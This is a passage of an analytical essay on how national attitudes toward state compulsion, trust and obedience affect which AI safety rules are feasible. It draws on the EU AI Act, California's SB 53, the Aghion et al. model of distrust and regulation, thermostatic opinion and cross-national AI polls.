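# How National Attitudes Toward State Intervention Shape Feasible AI Safety Regulation

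## What does it mean for a country to accept compulsion, and for an AI rule to be feasible?

AI safety regulation consists of the laws, standards and official guidance through which governments try to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. Governments differ widely in how much compulsion they use. In 2024 the European Union adopted the AI Act, a binding law with heavy fines. The legal scholar Smuha points out in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689* that regulators elsewhere had mostly issued ethics guidelines and recommendations.

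A popular explanation for such differences is that people in some countries tolerate orders from the state more readily than people in others, so their governments can write stricter AI rules and keep them for longer. Compulsion here means a legal requirement or ban backed by penalties, as opposed to advice, voluntary standards or incentives. Tolerance for compulsion is how far a population accepts it, whether it falls on firms or individuals. A rule is feasible if a government can adopt it, enforce it and keep it in force under the country's actual politics.

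A feasible rule may still be ineffective. *Public acceptability of government intervention to change health-related behaviours* (Diepeveen, Ling and colleagues, 2013) reviews 200 studies of attitudes to rules on smoking, drinking, diet and exercise. The least intrusive measures had the most support but were often the least effective. In one poll it cites, 82% of people supported labels on drinks, which nobody has shown to reduce drinking, while 45% supported a minimum price per unit of alcohol, which has good evidence behind it.

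### From attitudes to lasting rules

According to the popular explanation, attitudes toward the state shape how much AI regulation people want, and those preferences shape the laws that legislators adopt. Authorities then enforce those laws, and the laws survive. A rule is durable if it stays in force at its original strength, and fragile if it is delayed, diluted or repealed.

Any of these links can fail while the others hold. People can dislike the state and still want it to restrain AI companies, perhaps because they dislike the companies more. Legislators can pass a bill that never becomes law, as in 2024, when California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of advanced AI. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes SB 1047 as a stricter version of SB 53, which the same governor signed a year later. Rules can also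 exist without anyone able to enforce them. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, catalogued the rules for general-purpose AI (models that can do many kinds of task) in places that host no leading developer. Almost every body that these governments had set up to evaluate AI lacked the power to act on its findings. Governments can also scale back a law after passing it, as when the EU postponed part of the AI Act in 2026.

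Even if no link fails outright, the relationship between attitudes and the survival of rules can be weak. Suppose each stage depends only on the stage just before it, the relationships are linear, and the correlation across every link is 0.7, which would be high for this sort of data. The correlation between attitudes and survival is then 0.7 to the fourth power, or about 0.24, and attitudes account for roughly 6% of the variation in how well rules last. The 0.7 is made up, but the arithmetic is a reason to be careful with evidence about a single link. Even a solid survey showing that more statist countries want more AI regulation would be weak evidence for the whole chain.

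In practice, attitudes may affect a later stage of regulation without affecting the earlier ones. The OECD argues in *Drivers of trust over time* (2026) that governments people trust can win support for policies without relying on heavy enforcement. If so, trust could help a rule at the enforcement stage even in a country where it did nothing to create demand for the rule.

Public attitudes also mainly affect a state's willingness to control AI, not its ability. *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026), from CERRE, a Brussels think tank on regulation, treats a state as controlling AI only where it has both. A tolerant public can make a government more willing, but it does much less for ability, which depends on things like technical staff, market size and where the companies are. Even if people in Chile or Kenya fully accepted state intervention, their governments would still have no frontier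 developer (a company whose models are at or near the limit of current general capability) to inspect at home.

Policy can also shape attitudes. Diepeveen and colleagues found that health measures generally became more popular once governments had introduced them. Support for smoking bans rose after the bans began, and more so among smokers than non-smokers. Alcohol controls were an exception in some places, where three studies reported that support for the more intrusive ones fell over time. So if people in a strictly regulated country support strict rules, that support may have developed after the rules were introduced.

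### Attitudes that people run together

Calling a country "statist" or "freedom-loving" combines at least five attitudes that do not necessarily occur together: views on the state's role in the economy, views on paternalism, trust in government, trust in other people, and willingness to obey.

Views on the economy come closest to what most people mean by attitudes toward state intervention. The ISSP's *Role of Government VI* (2025), a questionnaire that the International Social Survey Programme wrote for use in many countries in 2026, includes items on whether respondents favour less government regulation of business and whether the government should keep prices under control. A separate item covers strict laws to make industry do less damage to the environment. A person can consistently want fewer rules on business in general and strict ones on pollution, and AI could easily be another such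 exception. Other items cover video surveillance in public places and government monitoring of e-mail, and presumably many people who favour price controls would oppose both.

Paternalism is interference with people against their will and for their own good, as with seat-belt laws. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* separates pure cases, in which the state restricts the same people it protects, from impure ones, such as a ban on making cigarettes, which restricts manufacturers to protect smokers. A ban on air pollution is not paternalistic, because the people who breathe the air never agreed to the risk. Much of AI safety resembles the pollution case. A model that helps someone build a biological weapon endangers people who have never used it, so dislike of the nanny state is a poor guide to how the public will feel about a rule against such a model. That dislike should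 matter more for limits on products such as AI companion apps for adults, whose users take on the risk themselves.

Trust in government is a separate attitude. The OECD defines trust as a belief that a person or institution will act consistently with one's expectation of positive behaviour, and it measures trust in the national government on a scale from 0 to 10. In its 2025 survey of 33 member countries, an average of 40% of people gave a score of 6 or more and 43% gave 4 or less. Police and courts scored better than national governments, so the answer depends partly on which part of the state people have in mind. People can also trust a government without wanting it to do more. Switzerland is one of only eight countries in the survey where a majority trusts the national government, and some Swiss respondents may trust it because it leaves them alone. Regulatory trust is narrower. It is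 confidence that one's own government will regulate AI well, and someone can lack that confidence and still want AI regulated.

Social trust is the belief that most other people can be trusted. According to the OECD, it can predispose people to trust institutions, but the two kinds of trust are distinct. The effect of social trust on demand for rules is not obvious in advance. People who expect others to behave decently may see less need for compulsion, or they may accept it more easily because they expect everyone else to comply.

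The first question in the ISSP questionnaire is about willingness to obey, and respondents choose between obeying the law without exception and following their conscience on occasion. Willingness to obey a law differs from support for it, since people can obey laws they never wanted and ignore laws they voted for, such as speed limits. In the chain, willingness to obey matters mainly for enforcement, and how much it matters there depends on who must obey the rule.

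### Compulsion of firms and compulsion of citizens

A vaccine mandate or a seat-belt law binds nearly everybody and works only if millions of people comply, whereas a safety rule for frontier models binds a handful of companies, most of them American. SB 53, for instance, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. According to outside estimates of training compute, no developer headquartered in any of the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues mapped had crossed that line by mid-2026. Those jurisdictions include France, home of Mistral, and Canada, home of Cohere.

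When an AI rule applies to only a few powerful firms, its feasibility depends on whether voters want it and whether the state can enforce it. The public's willingness to obey hardly matters. CERRE notes that this concentration makes enforcement both easier and harder. A government can watch five companies more easily than five thousand, but the five can push back harder and are more likely to capture the regulator, so that it ends up serving the companies it regulates.

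Public health researchers have measured how much public support for a rule depends on whom it targets. Many use the "intervention ladder", introduced in the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Public health* (2007), which ranks government measures in eight steps, from doing nothing to removing choice. Acceptance is expected to fall as measures become more intrusive. Ramamoorthy, Muhajarine and Gauvin (2025) found roughly that pattern across 15 studies of diet and exercise policy in *A scoping review of studies applying the Nuffield's 'intervention ladder' framework*, except that people accepted highly intrusive measures when these fell on industry or protected children. Diepeveen and colleagues also report more support for intrusive measures against businesses than against individuals, but cite only one survey report for this. In *Exploring public support for novel tobacco and alcohol control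 policies*, Buss, Shahab and colleagues found that people in Great Britain were generally less keen on policies that affected them directly.

None of these studies is about AI, and most come from a few English-speaking countries. Still, they give reason to be wary of applying national comparisons from one kind of rule to another. Diepeveen and colleagues cite 88% support in China, and 46% in the United States, for measures that partly restrict unhealthy behaviour or make it more expensive. Those measures affect what people themselves smoke and eat, and health surveys cannot show whether the gap would be nearly as wide for a rule on a dozen AI companies.

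The contrast between firms and citizens is also less clear for AI rules in general than for frontier-model rules, which bind only a few companies. Schwab and colleagues found that existing duties mostly fall on the organisations that buy, deploy or host AI systems. Rules on hiring software or credit scoring apply to employers and banks across the economy, so these rules have many more potential opponents than frontier-model rules do.

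### The EU AI Act and a ladder of stringency

The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, sorts AI mainly by how risky its use is. It bans eight practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and Springlex's *Article 99 Penalties* gives the maximum fine as €35 million or, for companies, up to 7% of turnover. It permits high-risk uses, such as AI in hiring, credit scoring, policing or medical devices, but the European Commission's *Scope and objectives* says that before putting such a system on the market, its provider must manage its risks, document it, provide for human oversight and pass a conformity assessment, which is a check against the Act's requirements. Providers of general-purpose models must document their models, respect copyright law and publish a summary of their training data. If a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10^25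 operations of training compute, the provider must also evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. Chatbots and deepfakes face lighter transparency duties, and most other AI faces no new obligations. The Act covers any company that puts AI on the EU market, wherever it is based, and exempts purely military and national-security systems. Its bans took effect in February 2025 and its general-purpose duties in August 2025, while a 2026 amendment delayed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028.

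Stringency is how much a rule demands and how hard authorities enforce it. Going by form alone, AI rules fall on a rough ladder, with at least one real case on every rung:

1. A voluntary standard. Independent experts wrote the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which helps companies show that they comply with the AI Act. Companies are free not to sign it, although the duties underneath it bind them anyway.
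2. A labelling duty. Under the AI Act, deepfakes must carry a clear and visible label.
3. A published safety plan. SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* explains. The company decides what goes into the plan, and California's attorney general can seek civil penalties if it breaks the law.
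4. Mandatory risk assessment or outside testing. The AI Act's duty to evaluate models with systemic risk belongs here. So does its stricter requirement that an independent body check certain high-risk systems.
5. Government power to block a model. Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office, a unit of the European Commission, has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, require corrective measures and issue fines. Those measures can include withdrawing a model from the EU market. A licensing system, under which a developer needs permission before release, would go further.
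6. An outright ban with criminal penalties. Italy's 2025 AI law made it a crime, with one to five years in prison, to harm someone by spreading deceptive AI-made images, video or audio of them without their consent.

The AI Act's bans fall just short of the top rung because their fines are administrative. The Italian offence applies to the person who spreads a deepfake, not specifically to the company that built the model. Similarly, the rules that Schwab and colleagues collected prohibit things people do with AI nearly four times as often as they prohibit things AI systems can do. Bills to ban superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, would apply the prohibition to developers.

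A rule's rung also doesn't determine how much effect it has. A labelling law that inspectors enforce every week may change more than a testing duty that nobody checks. Of the twenty jurisdictions in the Schwab study, sixteen had provisions in at least three of the four areas it covered (risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting), so they would look much alike if compared by the topics their AI documents mention. But only 22% of all those provisions were in binding law, and no jurisdiction outside the EU legally required a model's developer to have it evaluated.

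## How do countries differ in their attitudes to the state, and does distrust mean less demand for rules?

The popular explanation starts from national attitudes to the state. Researchers have measured these attitudes in several ways, and a country can look statist on one measure but not on another.

### Survey questions and national scores

The International Social Survey Programme (ISSP) ran its Role of Government module in 1985, 1990, 1996, 2006 and 2016, with a sixth round in 2026. ISSP guidance lets translators add "of any party" after "government", so that people answer about the state and not about whoever holds office. One item asks people to rate "Less government regulation of business" on a five-point scale from strongly in favour to strongly against. The newest published answers date from 2016, when 48,720 people in 35 countries took part. *An Overview of Attitudes and Opinions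 On the Role of Government* (Hadler, Eder and Mayer, 2019) tabulated answers from seven countries with long records and found no clear growth in support for deregulation over three decades, though views on the economy fluctuated more than views on civil liberties.

Respondents to the World Values Survey, which began in 1981, place their views on a ten-point scale between two opposed statements. One scale is about whether people should take more responsibility for themselves or the government should take more responsibility for providing for everyone. Another is about whether private or government ownership of business should increase, and was still in use in the American round of 2017 (World Values Survey, *Private vs state ownership of business*, 2024). *Does social distrust always lead to a stronger support for government intervention?* (Pitlik and Kouba, 2014) combines these two scales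 with a third, on whether competition is good or harmful, into an index from 0 (least support for intervention) to 1. Its averages for the 2000s cover 37 mostly rich countries and range from 0.33 in the United States to 0.50 in South Korea.

Cultural tightness is a separate measure of how strong a society's norms are and how little it tolerates people who break them. In *Differences Between Tight and Loose Cultures* (2011), the psychologist Michele Gelfand and colleagues had 6,823 people in 33 nations rate six statements, such as that their country has many social norms people are supposed to follow. Scores ran from 1.6 in Ukraine to 12.3 in Pakistan. Neighbours and co-workers enforce most of these norms, so tightness is at best a rough proxy for willingness to obey the state.

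The table compares the three sources for six countries. The first two columns show the 2016 answers that Hadler and colleagues tabulated. In those columns and the last one, the German figures cover only the former West Germany.

| Country | Obey the law without exception | Strongly favour less regulation of business | Support for intervention, 2000s (0 to 1) | Cultural tightness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
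| United States | 41% | 18% | 0.33 | 5.1 |
| United Kingdom | 50% | 8% | 0.33 | 6.9 |
| Australia | 38% | 16% | 0.39 | 4.4 |
| Germany | 38% | 14% | 0.39 | 6.5 |
| Norway | 54% | 8% | 0.37 | 9.5 |
| Hungary | 54% | 22% | 0.48 | 2.9 |

Of the six populations, Hungarians most favour state intervention, but they are also the most likely to want less regulation of business. They match Norwegians on obeying the law, although Norway has the tightest culture in the table and Hungary the loosest. The British and the Americans score the same on intervention, but Americans are more than twice as likely to strongly favour less regulation. A researcher could probably make any of these countries look statist by choosing the right measure.

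National averages also leave out most of the variation in attitudes. Pitlik and Kouba report that about 94% of the variation in their index is between people in the same country and only about 6% is between countries. The gap between the United States and South Korea is 0.17, smaller than the standard deviation across individuals of about 0.20. The averages also change over time. Switzerland's rose from 0.25 in the 1990s to 0.36 in the 2000s, while Britain's fell from 0.38 to 0.33.

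Other research asks people about specific policies. Cass Sunstein, Lucia Reisch and colleagues surveyed people in more than a dozen countries about nudges, which are measures that steer people's choices without removing any option. In *A Worldwide Consensus on Nudging?* (2018), Sunstein, Reisch and Rauber reported majority support for most nudges in nearly every country surveyed. Support was overwhelming in China and South Korea and more cautious in Japan, Denmark and Hungary. Several of these nudges are compulsory for firms. For example, a calorie labelling rule requires restaurant chains to print calorie counts but leaves diners free to order what they like. The surveys are therefore decent evidence that people in very different countries accept mild compulsion of firms, but weaker evidence about support for bans.

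In a further survey of five countries, Sunstein, Reisch and Kaiser found that people who trust public institutions approve of nudges more, which fits the common-sense view that distrustful people want the state to do less. But the best-known research on trust and regulation found nearly the opposite.

### Distrust and regulation in 57 countries

In *Regulation and Distrust* (2010), Aghion, Algan and colleagues compared up to 57 countries. They measured distrust as the share of World Values Survey respondents who said one must "be very careful in dealing with people" rather than that "most people can be trusted", averaged over survey waves from 1981 to about 2000. Their main measure of regulation was the logarithm of the number of steps an entrepreneur had to complete to open a business legally in 1999.

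Distrusting countries had more steps, and distrust alone accounted for 32% of the variation between countries. The Nordic and English-speaking countries combined high trust with few steps, while Mediterranean, Latin American and African countries tended to have low trust and many steps.

The main regression controls for income per head, years of schooling and population. The coefficient on distrust is 1.43, with a standard error of 0.38, and the regression accounts for 52% of the variation. Because the outcome is a logarithm, ten percentage points more distrust goes with about 15% more steps. A country where 90% of people distrust others would have about twice as many steps as one where 40% do.

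The link is weaker for labour law. Distrust of other people accounted for 11% of the variation in how rigid employment rules were, and with the controls the result was significant only at the 10% level. Finland, Norway and Sweden are exceptions, with trusting populations and rigid employment contracts. Distrust of civil servants and of companies predicted labour rules better than distrust of other people did.

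The correlation between distrust and regulation did not hold among poor countries. Controlling for education and population helped, but not enough to restore it. Some of the main exceptions were formerly communist countries with high distrust and light regulation. Aghion and colleagues say these countries had not yet settled after the end of central planning. That may be right, but it makes the theory harder to refute, since any country that doesn't fit could still be in transition.

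More steps might simply reflect bad government, so the researchers also looked at what people wanted. In ISSP surveys from 1990 and 1996, about 92% of Russians, 82% of East Germans, 78% of Spaniards and 60% of the French agreed that the government should control wages by law. In the English-speaking and Nordic countries, fewer than half agreed. Distrust accounted for 33% of the variation in support for wage control, and that support accounted for 39% of the variation in actual labour rigidity.

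Those two figures correspond to correlations of about 0.57 and 0.62. Their product, 0.36, is close to the direct correlation between distrust and labour rigidity, which is about 0.33. This is what one would expect if distrust affected labour law mostly through public demand, although the wage question covers only about twenty countries, too few to expect so close a match.

Within countries, too, people who distrust others favor government responsibility slightly more. They stood 0.16 points closer to the government end of the ten-point scale, after controls for age, gender, education and income. In a 2006 survey of formerly communist countries, people who distrusted others were 4 percentage points more likely to prefer a planned economy, and even those who distrusted the government were 3 points more likely to.

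### Why people might want rules from officials they think corrupt

Aghion and colleagues account for that last finding with a model in which distrust and regulation feed each other.

Families first decide, at no cost, whether to raise their children to be civic or uncivic. Let α be the share who become civic. Each person can then do routine work, which yields 0 and harms nobody, or start a business, which yields an amount between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. A civic entrepreneur earns a small extra amount, ε. An uncivic one harms everybody else, for example by polluting or selling dangerous goods. If everyone were an uncivic entrepreneur, each person would suffer harm e. The model assumes that e is greater than 1, so this harm exceeds anything a business can earn.

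People then vote on whether to leave business open to all or to require an official's permission. The winning policy is the one with the higher total output after subtracting harm.

Officials come from the same population, so the same share of them is civic, and they cannot tell good applicants from bad. A civic official refuses everyone for fear of the harm. An uncivic official demands a bribe. Civic applicants won't pay, and uncivic applicants pay only if their business would earn more than the bribe. A share 1 − b of uncivic applicants will pay a bribe of size b, so the official's expected income is proportional to b(1 − b), which is highest at b = 1/2. Under regulation, therefore, only the more productive half of uncivic applicants can open a business, and only if they meet an uncivic official.

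Net output per person is then:

- without regulation: 1/2 + αε − (1 − α)e
- with regulation: (1 − α)² × (3/4 − e) / 2

The 1/2 is the average yield of a business, and the 3/4 is the average yield of the more productive half. The squared term is the chance that an uncivic applicant meets an uncivic official.

Suppose that e = 2 and that ε is too small to affect the totals.

| | 90% civic | 40% civic |
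|---|---|---|
| Net output without regulation | 0.30 | −0.70 |
| Net output with regulation | −0.006 | −0.225 |
| Result of the vote | no regulation | regulation |
| Payoff to a civic person | 0.30, plus ε | −0.36 |
| Payoff to an uncivic person | 0.30 | −0.135 |

In the more civic society, the few bad entrepreneurs do less damage than a ban on business would. In the less civic one, regulation is corrupt and output is negative, but the result would be three times worse without regulation. Regulation becomes the better option when fewer than about 73% of people are civic.

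The last two rows show why both societies are stable. In the trusting society, a civic upbringing has a slightly higher payoff, so more families choose it until everybody is civic and nobody sees a need for rules. In the distrustful society, an uncivic upbringing has a payoff 0.225 higher, because uncivic people can pay bribes to open businesses and collect bribes as officials. More families therefore choose it, until nobody is civic and the rules become permanent.

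At the bad end point, net output is −0.625 with regulation and −1.5 without it. It would be 0 if the state could stop all private business. So people there reasonably want more control than they already have, even from officials they know to be corrupt, because the businesses do more harm than the officials.

The size of the harm matters as much as the level of trust. In the same equations, raising e from 2 to 10 moves the share of civic people above which a society votes against regulation from 73% to about 95%, so even a society with 90% civic people votes to regulate. A frontier model that could help someone make a biological weapon looks more like e = 10 than e = 2. If the equations are roughly right, the link between distrust and demand for rules should weaken as the harm gets larger, because trusting societies will want rules too. Data on the number of steps needed to open a shop are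 unlikely to show this effect.

The model is highly simplified, as its creators admit. It treats regulation as a ban on entry with corrupt exceptions, and it includes no inspector who can tell a careful company from a reckless one. Most safety law exists mainly to make that distinction.

The researchers also tested whether regulation affects trust, using the end of communism, which they treat as a sudden cut in state control of distrustful societies. Between about 1990 and 2000, the share of people who thought taking a bribe could be justified rose by 7.7 percentage points more in the formerly communist countries than in the OECD countries. Support for government ownership and distrust of civil servants also rose more. Distrust of other people, the central measure in the theory, rose by only 2.5 points more, a difference that could easily be due to chance, though it rose significantly more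 among the young than among the old, as the model predicts. The researchers conclude that the evidence supports all their predictions about the transition, which seems too strong. The results held after controlling for growth, unemployment and inequality, but those economies were collapsing in several ways at once, and a single historical upheaval is weak evidence for a general rule about regulation.

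### Later tests and rival explanations

All of this rests on data about 25 years old, and many governments have since made it much easier to register a company. But the broad pattern lasted into the next decade. Pitlik and Kouba studied 37 countries and found that those with more trust had freer labour, credit and business rules in 2000–2009.

What did not hold up so well is the claim about individuals. Using answers from over 100,000 people in surveys between 1990 and 2008, Pitlik and Kouba found that social trust on its own had practically no relationship with support for intervention (a coefficient of −0.001 on their 0-to-1 index). What mattered was whom people trusted more, the state or big companies. Their preferred equation implies that the effect of social trust on support for intervention is

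−0.004 + 0.052 × (trust in the state − trust in companies),

with both kinds of trust measured from 0 to 1. For someone who scores the state at 0.75 and companies at 0.25, trusting other people goes with slightly more support for intervention, +0.022. Swap the two scores and it goes with slightly less, −0.030. These are small effects either way.

Distrust of companies appears to affect support for intervention more than distrust of the state does. Moving from complete confidence in companies to none went with a rise of 0.093 in support for intervention, about half a standard deviation. Moving from no confidence in the state to complete confidence went with a rise of only 0.022. So distrust can raise or lower the demand for rules, depending on whom people distrust. Aghion and colleagues expected distrustful people to want more control even from a government they thought corrupt, but Pitlik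 and Kouba found that distrustful people may want less control if they trust the state even less than business.

Czeglédi, an economist at the University of Debrecen, describes the usual assumption that people weigh the harm they expect from markets against the harm they expect from government. Czeglédi proposes a different explanation for the same trust gap, so the correlation does not establish how people reason.

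The kind of intervention matters too. *Cooperation or Punishment* (Harring and Lapuente, 2016) analysed answers on environmental policy from 40,000 people in 37 countries. It reports that people with little trust in others or in institutions want more regulation but are less willing to pay taxes for the same purpose. Trust in institutions mattered more than trust in other people. This helps explain why Denmark and Sweden, where trust is high, regulate business lightly by rich-country standards but tax and redistribute a lot. However, the survey question used to measure support for regulation doesn't mention it. Respondents said whether they agreed that the government should reduce pollution, "but it should not cost me any money". Someone who agrees may want strict rules, or may just want someone else to pay.

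Aghion and colleagues say their evidence is consistent with distrust causing regulation but does not prove it. To establish the direction of causation, they would have needed a factor that directly affects only one of the two, and they rejected the obvious candidates. Legal tradition, for instance, affects how much a country regulates, but colonists who brought French or English law may have brought their attitudes as well. In the Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Regulation and Economic Opportunity* (2021), a chapter on trust objects that this literature relies only on comparisons between countries, which do not show how trust and regulation change within a country over time.

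Cline, Williamson and Xiong (2022), in *Trust, regulation, and market efficiency*, explain regulation with little reference to public demand. Firms often lobby for rules that keep competitors out. Where people trust each other, ordinary business is cheaper to conduct, so lobbying is relatively less profitable, and politicians are more accountable for doing favours. Distrustful countries would then have more rules because companies wanted them. This explanation fits licences and start-up procedures fairly well. If it is right, much of the correlation between distrust and regulation across countries has nothing to do with how voters feel about the state, but it doesn't explain why distrustful individuals ask for more control in surveys.

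Devine's *Political trust and redistribution preferences* found that changes in political trust had a negligible effect on how much redistribution people wanted. It combines four survey experiments in the United Kingdom, designed to shift people's trust in politics, with 19 years of repeated interviews in Switzerland. The result would need testing before it could be applied to regulation, but it is a reason not to assume that when two attitudes go together, one causes the other. Distrust does affect other political views. Kelly (2025), in *Political distrust and preferences for regime type*, used similar methods and found that it lowers support for democracy and raises support for authoritarian rule.

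Rules may also affect trust. In *Externalities and Distrust*, Daniele, Martinangeli and colleagues (2026) argue that regulation can reduce trust in government both among people worried about a harm, who think the rules too lax, and among people who aren't worried, who resent having to obey them. They also argue that rules set a standard for judging neighbours, so trust in other people falls when someone visibly breaks them. A large survey experiment after the Covid-19 pandemic supported these predictions. The strictness of enforcement may matter less than the existence of the rule. Grimmelikhuijsen and colleagues (2025) presented 5,765 people in six countries with different styles of enforcement and found no overall effect on trust in the regulator, according to a summary by IDP, a Brazilian university.

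Pandemic rules applied to everyone, and anyone could see a neighbour without a mask. A testing requirement for a few AI developers would give people much less reason to resent each other, so it should do less damage to trust between citizens. People would presumably still disagree about whether the government is too lax or too strict.

### The thermostat: what "more regulation" means in a poll

Several of the questions above record whether people want more or less than there is now, which affects every comparison based on them. On climate policy, the 2026 ISSP questionnaire has people choose whether the government should "do more, less, or the same as now". The spending items work the same way, and so do the World Values Survey items on whether government ownership or responsibility should increase.

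The political scientist Christopher Wlezien worked out what such answers measure in *The Public as Thermostat* (1995). A thermostat calls for heat until the room reaches the set temperature and then stops calling. In the same way, Wlezien argued, the public's relative preference R is the gap between the level of policy it prefers, P*, and the level it has, P:

R = P* − P

If the government raises P and P* does not change, R falls. Wlezien tested this on public spending in the United States, using polls on whether the government was spending too much or too little. P* cannot be observed directly, so the analysis used factors that should shift it, such as dislike of the Soviet Union for defence, and then added actual spending. Demand for more spending fell when spending rose.

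The same arithmetic works for AI rules if we number the rungs of the ladder of stringency from 1, a voluntary standard, to 6, a criminal ban. In a hypothetical group of 100 people, 10 want rung 1, 20 want rung 2 (labelling), 30 want rung 3 (a published safety plan), 30 want rung 4 (mandatory assessment or testing) and 10 want rung 5 (power to block a model). Their average preferred rung is 3.1.

At first the country has only a voluntary standard, which is rung 1. Ten people are content with that and the other 90 want more, so a poll finds 90% in favour of more regulation, and the average relative preference is 3.1 − 1 = 2.1 rungs. Then the legislature requires companies to publish safety plans, which moves the country to rung 3. Now 40 people want more, 30 are content and 30 want less, so the average relative preference falls to 0.1 rungs. Support for "more AI regulation" has dropped from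 90% to 40% although nobody has changed their mind, and a newspaper could easily report a backlash.

Comparisons between countries have the same problem. If people in one country want rung 4 and already have it, while people in another want rung 2 and have no rules, a far larger majority in the second country will support "more regulation", even though people there want much less regulation overall.

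People also answer survey questions based on the rules they think they have. If few of them have heard of a new law, demand for more rules may hardly change after it passes. The level of regulation people prefer (P*) can also change at the same time as the actual level (P). This happened with the smoking bans that became more popular once in force. People came to approve of the existing level, though fewer of them may have wanted anything stricter.

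Sweden's low score on Pitlik and Kouba's index, 0.35, may partly reflect that Swedes already have a large state and feel no need to add to it, since two of the index's three items concern a change from the present. Few Norwegians strongly want less regulation of business, but they may be content with the rules they have. Comparisons between people in one country are safer because they all live under the same rules.

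The main finding of Aghion and colleagues still holds, and if anything looks stronger. Their wage question is about whether the law should control wages, not whether it should control them more. On items about wanting more regulation than now, heavy existing regulation ought to reduce demand, so any extra demand in distrustful, heavily regulated countries suggests that people there prefer a level even higher than the one they have.

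Polls that offer only "more", "less" or "the same" therefore measure the gap between current rules and the rules people want, and they can't show the strictest rule a public would accept. In the example, 90% wanted more regulation at the start, but only 10% wanted the government to have the power to block a model. Asking about a particular rule gives a better idea of that limit, especially if the question mentions a cost. The ISSP's spending questions include a reminder that "much more" might require a tax increase, but its question on regulating business does not.

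## What do people in different countries want from AI rules?

International pollsters have asked much more about how people feel about AI, and whom they trust to control it, than about which rules they want. Their results broadly agree. Worry is more common in rich countries, trust in governments to regulate AI is high in much of Asia, and regulation is popular almost everywhere. But each pattern has large exceptions, and the numbers depend heavily on how the question is worded.

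### Worry about AI

Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, surveyed more than 50,000 people in 37 countries between February and June 2026. According to The News International's *Do people trust China more than the US on AI?* (2026), 37% of people in the median country were more concerned than excited about AI, and 41% were equally concerned and excited. According to Lippert's *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (2026), concern was especially widespread in high-income countries, and it had grown in some places. In Australia, South Korea and the United States, about seven in ten adults or more expected AI to cost jobs over the next two decades.

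*How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports on a similar, earlier Pew survey, run in 25 countries in 2025. Between January and April, interviewers reached 28,333 adults outside the United States, by phone in most of the rich countries and face to face in the poorer ones. Two American samples, of 3,605 and 5,023 adults, answered in March and June. In the median country, 34% were more concerned than excited, 42% felt both equally and 16% were more excited. The rise from 34% to 37% does not show a trend, because at least a dozen of the 37 countries in the later survey were new, and changing the list of countries can change the median.

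A country's income was a fairly weak guide to concern about AI in 2025. The median share of people who were mainly concerned was 36% in the 16 high-income countries and 31% in the nine middle-income ones. About half of Americans, Italians and Australians were mainly concerned, as were 48% of people in middle-income Brazil. High-income South Korea had the lowest share, at 16%.

Rich countries may worry more because people there have heard more about AI. Across the 25 countries, the correlation between income per head and the share who had heard a lot about AI was 0.81. Moira Fagan, a Pew researcher, made this link in 2026 for worries about job losses. But within many countries, people who have heard more about AI feel more positive about it in general. In South Korea in 2025, 39% of people who had heard a lot were mainly excited, against 19% of those who had heard a little. So awareness can't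 be the whole explanation. Hampson, Samson and Simpson polled 16 countries with the research firm Ipsos. In *Ipsos Global Survey* (2025), they suggest that people in emerging economies see AI as a way to get health care and financial services, while people in advanced economies associate it with lost jobs, bias and disinformation.

Other polls show a similar divide. GZERO Media (2026) reports that in a June 2026 poll by the firm Public First, people in advanced economies were generally the most pessimistic about AI, and Americans and Canadians were the most negative about whether it would make society better. Loss of human control over advanced AI was among the most common fears. The Next Web reports that people in Asian and emerging markets were far more optimistic in the same poll. In Pew's June 2026 survey of 3,488 Americans, 52% were mainly concerned about AI, up from 37% in 2021, according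 to a summary by the polling firm SSRS.

Gallup, another American pollster, published a 37-country survey five days after Pew's. Diego-Rosell (2026), in *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use*, reports that optimism outweighs concern across those countries, though worry is high in the West. This need not contradict Pew's result, because people can expect AI to do good and still be anxious about it. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, cites a 2025 Ipsos survey of 30 countries in which 59% of respondents agreed that AI products had more benefits than drawbacks and 52% agreed that the products made them nervous. At least 11% must therefore have agreed with both.

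### Trust in governments to regulate AI

Ipsos also measured trust in government to regulate AI, which averaged 54% across its 30 countries. Four of the five highest scores came from Southeast Asia: 81% in Singapore, 76% in Indonesia, 73% in Malaysia and 70% in Thailand. Trust was much lower in France (42%), Britain (39%) and the United States, which had the lowest score at 31%. Japan was second from the bottom at 32% and South Korea scored 46%, so the high trust found in Southeast Asia and India does not extend to all of Asia.

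In Pew's 2025 survey, a median of 55% trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively and 32% did not. Trust was highest in India, at 89%, and lowest in Greece, at 22%.

Much of people's trust in their country to regulate AI seems to reflect their general opinion of the government or of AI. In most of the 25 countries, supporters of the governing party were more likely to trust their country to regulate AI. In the United States, 54% of Republicans and people leaning Republican did so, compared with 36% of Democrats and people leaning Democratic. In 19 countries, people who were excited about AI trusted their country more than people who were concerned about it. The gap was widest in Greece, at 51% to 16%. High national trust can therefore come from people who see little need for regulation, so it is a poor measure of how much people want rules.

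People don't always trust their own government most to regulate AI. Among Greeks, 38% trusted the EU to do it and 22% trusted Greece. In Nigeria, 46% trusted their own country, while 79% trusted the United States and 79% trusted China. Americans trusted the EU (43%) about as much as they trusted the United States (44%).

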